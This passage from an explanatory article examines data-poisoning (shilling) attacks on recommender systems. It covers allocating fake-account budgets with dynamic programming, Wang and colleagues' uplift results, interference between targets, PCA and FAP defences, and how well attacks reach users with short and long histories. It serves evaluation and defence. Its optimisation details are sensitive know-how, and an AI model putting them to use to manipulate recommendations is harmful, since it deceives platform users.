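An attacker who always takes the largest immediate gain would miss the largest total. The first unit would go to B for a gain of 0.4 and the second to C for a gain of 0.3. The third would add 0.1 wherever it went, for a total of 0.8. This greedy attacker overlooks A because the first two units spent on A gain so little. The greedy method would find the largest total if each extra unit spent on a user never gained more than the one before.

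Dynamic programming finds the largest total without trying every division. It adds one user at a time and keeps the best total for each budget:

$$V_i(j) = \max_{k \le j}\big[\,V_{i-1}(j-k) + q_i(k)\,\big]$$

V_i(j) is the best total for the first i users with j units, and q_i(k) is user i's chance with k units. For A and B together, the best totals with 0, 1, 2 and 3 units are 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. When C is added and there are three units to divide, giving C 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them yields totals of 0.9, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.45, so the best total is still 0.9.

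A larger budget can make some users less likely to see the item. With two units, the attacker gets the largest total, 0.7, by spending one unit each on B and C. With three units, the attacker gets the largest total, 0.9, by spending all three on A, and the chances for B and C fall to 0. A chart of total hits against budget would show the rise from 0.7 to 0.9 but not the drop for B and C.

The division with the largest total is also fragile here. If a filter removed one of A's three units, the total would fall from 0.9 to 0.2. If it removed one unit from the even division, the total would still be at least 0.4.

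### Estimating the curves

In their paper on uplift modelling, Wang and colleagues estimate a curve of this kind for each target user and use dynamic programming to divide the fake accounts among the users. Their more accurate method uses matrix factorisation as a surrogate model. They give every target user the same number of accounts, train the surrogate about ten times with different seeds, and record how often the item enters each user's list. They repeat this for budgets of up to about six accounts per user. Each run takes roughly an hour, so ten runs at each of six budgets would take about 60 hours if run one after another.

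Wang and colleagues' faster method takes about a minute and needs no surrogate. As in the earlier example with Ana and the stove, it counts the items that the target user shares with each person who liked the target item, then adds up the counts. They report a rank correlation of at least 0.998 between this sum and recommenders' predicted scores. But they first sorted the user-item pairs by the sum and averaged them in 50 large groups, which removes most of the differences between individuals. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the method can predict one person's chance of a hit.

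With the paper's default settings, each similar account adds the same amount to the faster method's estimate, so that estimate also rises in a straight line. The estimated total is then largest when the users with the steepest lines get the maximum number of accounts. With 100 accounts and a limit of six per user, at most 17 of 50 target users would get any accounts unless some users tied.

In a case study of five users, the surrogate estimated that a third account would raise one user's chance by 0.2, while some others had low chances whatever the budget. Wang and colleagues describe accounts used on these low-chance users as wasted. That is true if the aim is the largest total, but an attacker who wanted every user to have some chance would have to use accounts on them.

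### What dividing the budget gained

Wang and colleagues tested their method on users who had shown some interest in the target item's category but were hard to reach. They added the method to three existing attacks: AUSH, Leg-UP and AIA, their name for the attack by Tang and colleagues. The table shows top-10 hit ratios for a popular film on MovieLens-1M when each attack used 100 fake accounts against the LightGCN recommender.

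| Target users | Attack | Aimed at everyone | Aimed at the group | Budget divided, fast method | Budget divided, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | AIA | 2% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50 | AUSH | 2% | 24% | 28% | 32% |
| 50 | Leg-UP | 4% | 14% | 18% | 26% |
| 100 | AIA | 18% | 20% | 33% | 44% |
| 100 | AUSH | 23% | 31% | 44% | 59% |
| 100 | Leg-UP | 22% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| 500 | AIA | 17% | 25% | 31% | 38% |
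| 500 | AUSH | 20% | 28% | 34% | 39% |
| 500 | Leg-UP | 21% | 26% | 40% | 43% |

In the group of 50, AIA reached 1 user when it aimed at everyone, 10 when it aimed at the group and 13 when it also used the surrogate to divide the budget. Most of the improvement came from aiming at the group. This was also true on average over all three attacks, three datasets and two items per dataset, where aiming at the group gained 11.6 of the 50 users and dividing the budget gained another 6.3.

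Wang and colleagues report that the gains from dividing the budget are statistically significant, but the hit ratios for 50 users may come from single runs, and a gain of three people in a single run could easily be chance. The surrogate version beat the group-aimed version in all 18 comparisons, which is better evidence for the gains.

The table can't show how group size alone affects an attack, because the larger groups evidently included people who were easier to reach. The group of 100 had half as many fake accounts per person as the group of 50, yet its hit ratios were higher. Even when AIA was aimed at everyone, its hit ratio rose from 2% to 18%.

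### When one user's accounts affect another

Adding up the curves assumes that a user's chance depends only on the accounts assigned to that user. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accounts meant for different users interfere with each other and leave this problem for future work.

The results for 500 users suggest that the interference is large. With 100 accounts, the attacker can assign an account to at most 100 people. But the surrogate version of AIA reached about 190 of the 500, and almost none of them had seen the film before the attack. So it must have reached at least 85 people to whom it had assigned no accounts. The corresponding versions of AUSH and Leg-UP reached more, about 195 and 215.

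Interference also affects the estimates. To measure the chance that six fake accounts will get the item recommended to a user, Wang and colleagues assign six to each of the 50 target users. This puts 300 fake accounts in the training data, whereas the real attack has only 100. The estimate could be too high if the other 294 accounts also help promote the item to that user, or too low if they pull the item's vector away from that user's tastes.

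Even a little interference can change the best division. In the example with A, B and C, suppose each unit spent on B also raised C's chance by 0.1. Spending two units on B and one on C would then give each a chance of 0.5, for a total of 1.0, more than the 0.9 from spending everything on A.

Evaluators can check for interference by comparing the total the curves predict with the hits the finished attack gets. They should use new training runs, because an attacker who chooses users by their estimated chances will tend to choose those whose estimates are too high.

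### Defences

Wang and colleagues also tested two methods for detecting fake accounts and removing them before training. PCA identifies groups of suspicious accounts, and FAP spreads suspicion scores through the network that links users to items. The table shows how many of the 50 target users saw the film.

| Attack | Aimed at the group: no defence | PCA | FAP | Budget divided, surrogate: no defence | PCA | FAP |
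|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA | 10 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| AUSH | 12 | 10 | 1 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| Leg-UP | 7 | 6 | 2 | 13 | 6 | 3 |

These figures assume that the labels of the two budget-dividing versions are swapped in the paper's defence table. The table's no-defence results for AIA and Leg-UP match the main table exactly only if the labels are switched back, and the AUSH results also fit better that way.

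On this reading, the advantage of dividing the budget with a surrogate nearly disappears. Under FAP, the advantage is one person for each attack. Under PCA, it is three people for AIA and none for Leg-UP, while AUSH does slightly worse with the budget divided. The faster method does better under FAP, reaching 6, 4 and 4 people. This may be because the surrogate version relies on users who need several accounts, as A does in the example, and loses them when the filter removes a few of those accounts. The number of accounts each user had left would test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues don't report it.

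### Attacks on one person

In a single run, an attack on one person either succeeds or fails, so only repeated training can show how reliable it is. One success in one run is compatible with a true success probability as low as 2.5%, while ten successes in ten runs raise this lower limit to 69%.

The term "single-user" can be confusing here. In *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, Huang and Li (2023) apply it to an attack that uses one fake account to try to promote an item to as many people as possible.

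Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, targeted individuals, although they tried to demote films instead of promoting them. They used 64 fake users against a matrix factorisation model trained on MovieLens data and assumed that the attacker knew how the model worked. For each of 55 randomly chosen people, they tried to remove the top film from that person's list. In 53 cases, the film fell out of the top 10.

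This success rate is high, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed if the recommender were retrained repeatedly. Christakopoulou and Banerjee adjusted the fake data step by step and stopped as soon as the film left the list. To save time, they updated the recommender from its previous state at each step instead of training it again from scratch. The film might well have returned to some lists after a full retraining.

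Lowering a film's average predicted score among all users who hadn't rated it was much harder. Only 6 of 29 films reached the intended drop of one point, and the averages for another 6 didn't fall at all. Predicted scores rose for some users and fell for others, and the largest changes had most of the influence on the average.

Christakopoulou and Banerjee then targeted the person with the highest predicted score for a film, since people with low scores wouldn't see it anyway. For *The Joy Luck Club*, attacking this one person also changed the film's scores for many others.

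| Users who hadn't rated the film | Average fall in its predicted score |
|---|---|
| The 5 with the highest scores before the attack | 8 |
| The 80 with the highest scores | More than 2 |
| All | 0.48 |
| The 5 with the lowest scores | About −6 (a rise) |

The overall average of 0.48 combines large changes in both directions. Falls of 8 points show that the model's predictions went far outside the 0-to-5 scale of its training data, so these changes can't be read as stars. The pattern still matters for measurement because an attack on one person can mainly affect a group of similar people, so an evaluator should also count hits among the named person's nearest neighbours.

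These results may not carry over to promotion. The film started at the top of each person's list and had to fall only ten places, while a promoted item may have to overtake thousands of others.

### Users with short and long histories

Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users*, promoted items to one person at a time. They mention a restaurant owner who might push an unsuitable recommendation to a competitor's customer so that the customer loses trust in the competitor. Their hit ratio is the share of attacked user-item pairs in which the item enters the person's top 10. They attacked each pair separately with a full budget, so this ratio isn't comparable with a group hit ratio, where one budget covers all members.

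The study compared slightly active users, who had fewer ratings than the median, with highly active users, who had more. Such groups are often called cold and warm users. The table shows top-10 hit ratios averaged over four recommenders and over attacks with 2, 10, 20 and 50 fake accounts.

| Dataset | What the attacker knows | Slightly active users | Highly active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Some of the person's preferences | 28.8% | 44.0% |
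| Yelp | Some similar users | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| MovieLens-1M | Some of the person's preferences | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| MovieLens-1M | Some similar users | 42.0% | 25.6% |

Active users were easier to reach than less active users on Yelp but harder to reach on MovieLens. Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that this is because the Yelp data are much sparser. A short Yelp history may give an attacker too little to imitate, while a user with a long MovieLens history may have so many well-documented neighbours that a few fake accounts have little influence. This explanation is a conjecture because it rests on only two datasets, which differ in many other ways.

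The two groups also represent different levels of activity across the datasets. The average user has fewer than 5 ratings in the Yelp sample and about 166 in MovieLens-1M, so many of the "highly active" Yelp users may have shorter histories than the "slightly active" MovieLens users.

The gap between active and less active users also depends on the recommender. For the first row of the table, Deldjoo and colleagues report that the hit ratio for active users was on average 2.393 times that for less active users. This figure averages four ratios, one of which is 5.243, from an item-based recommender with hit ratios of 35.0% for active users and 6.7% for less active users. Dividing the two averages in the table gives only about 1.5. With matrix factorisation, the two groups never differed by more than about 3 percentage points in these smaller attacks. The published rates fit samples of about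 30 pairs per group, so a single person could account for a difference of that size.

Gu and colleagues tested Agent4SR, their language-model attack on all users, on three Amazon datasets. They found that the least active 20% of real users tended to have higher hit ratios after the attack than the whole population. They suggest that the recommender has too little data about these users to model their tastes well, so false data can influence it more easily.

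This result doesn't fit easily with the sparsity explanation. The Amazon book data are closer in sparsity to the Yelp sample than to MovieLens-1M, with 0.34% of the table filled, compared with 0.09% for Yelp and 4.5% for MovieLens-1M. If sparsity protected people with short histories, the least active book buyers should have been harder to reach. But the attacks and recommenders also differ, so neither study establishes whether sparsity protects these users.

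Gu and colleagues don't report hit ratios without an attack, and the least active users might have seen the target items more often anyway. They also exclude users with fewer than five interactions, so their results don't cover newcomers. They compare the least active users with the whole population instead of the other 80%, which understates the gap.

Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, studied Yelp and Amazon reviews that a spam filter or other customers' votes had marked as suspect. They trained a recommender with and without the people who wrote these reviews, and compared how accurate its predictions were for other users. On the restaurant data, the average error was 1.039 with the suspect reviewers and 1.034 without them, a difference of less than 0.5%. Yet 26.6% of the genuine users got worse recommendations when the suspect reviews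 were included. The share was 5.6% for health products, 4% for hotels and 0.7% for beauty products.

The users who benefited from removing the reviews were mostly those who nearly always agreed with the majority or often disagreed with it. Part of the 26.6% may be chance, since any change to the training data makes predictions worse for some people. Shrestha and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether anyone saw a promoted item, but with either measure a small change in the average can hide effects on individual users.

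### What to publish beside the average

For a group, the evaluator should publish the distribution of the members' hit probabilities with and without the attack, which doesn't require naming anyone. If the camping shop trained its recommender 20 times with attack B, the result for the 50 eligible hikers might look like this.

| Runs in which the hiker sees the stove | Hikers, no attack | Hikers, attack B |
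|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 44 | 10 |
| 1 to 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 to 13 | 3 | 8 |
| 14 to 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 16 |

The average for attack B could still be 60%, but the table also shows that 16 hikers saw the stove every time and 10 never did. The number of hits in each run should accompany the distribution across hikers, which can't on its own reveal an attack that reaches everyone in some runs and no one in others.

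The evaluator should also divide the hits by subgroup. Activity is a natural way to group users, with cutoffs given as numbers of interactions so that readers can compare datasets. For example, one subgroup might be the 20 eligible hikers who have bought fewer than ten items from the shop.

| Hikers | Eligible | Average hits, no attack | Average hits, attack B | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 purchases | 20 | 1 (5%) | 9 (45%) | 40 points |
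| 10 or more purchases | 30 | 1 (3%) | 21 (70%) | 67 points |
| All | 50 | 2 (4%) | 30 (60%) | 56 points |

In this example, the attack works better on hikers with longer histories, although they were slightly less likely to see the stove without the attack. The evaluator should choose the subgroups before seeing the results, because anyone who checks enough traits will find a group that looks unusually vulnerable by chance.
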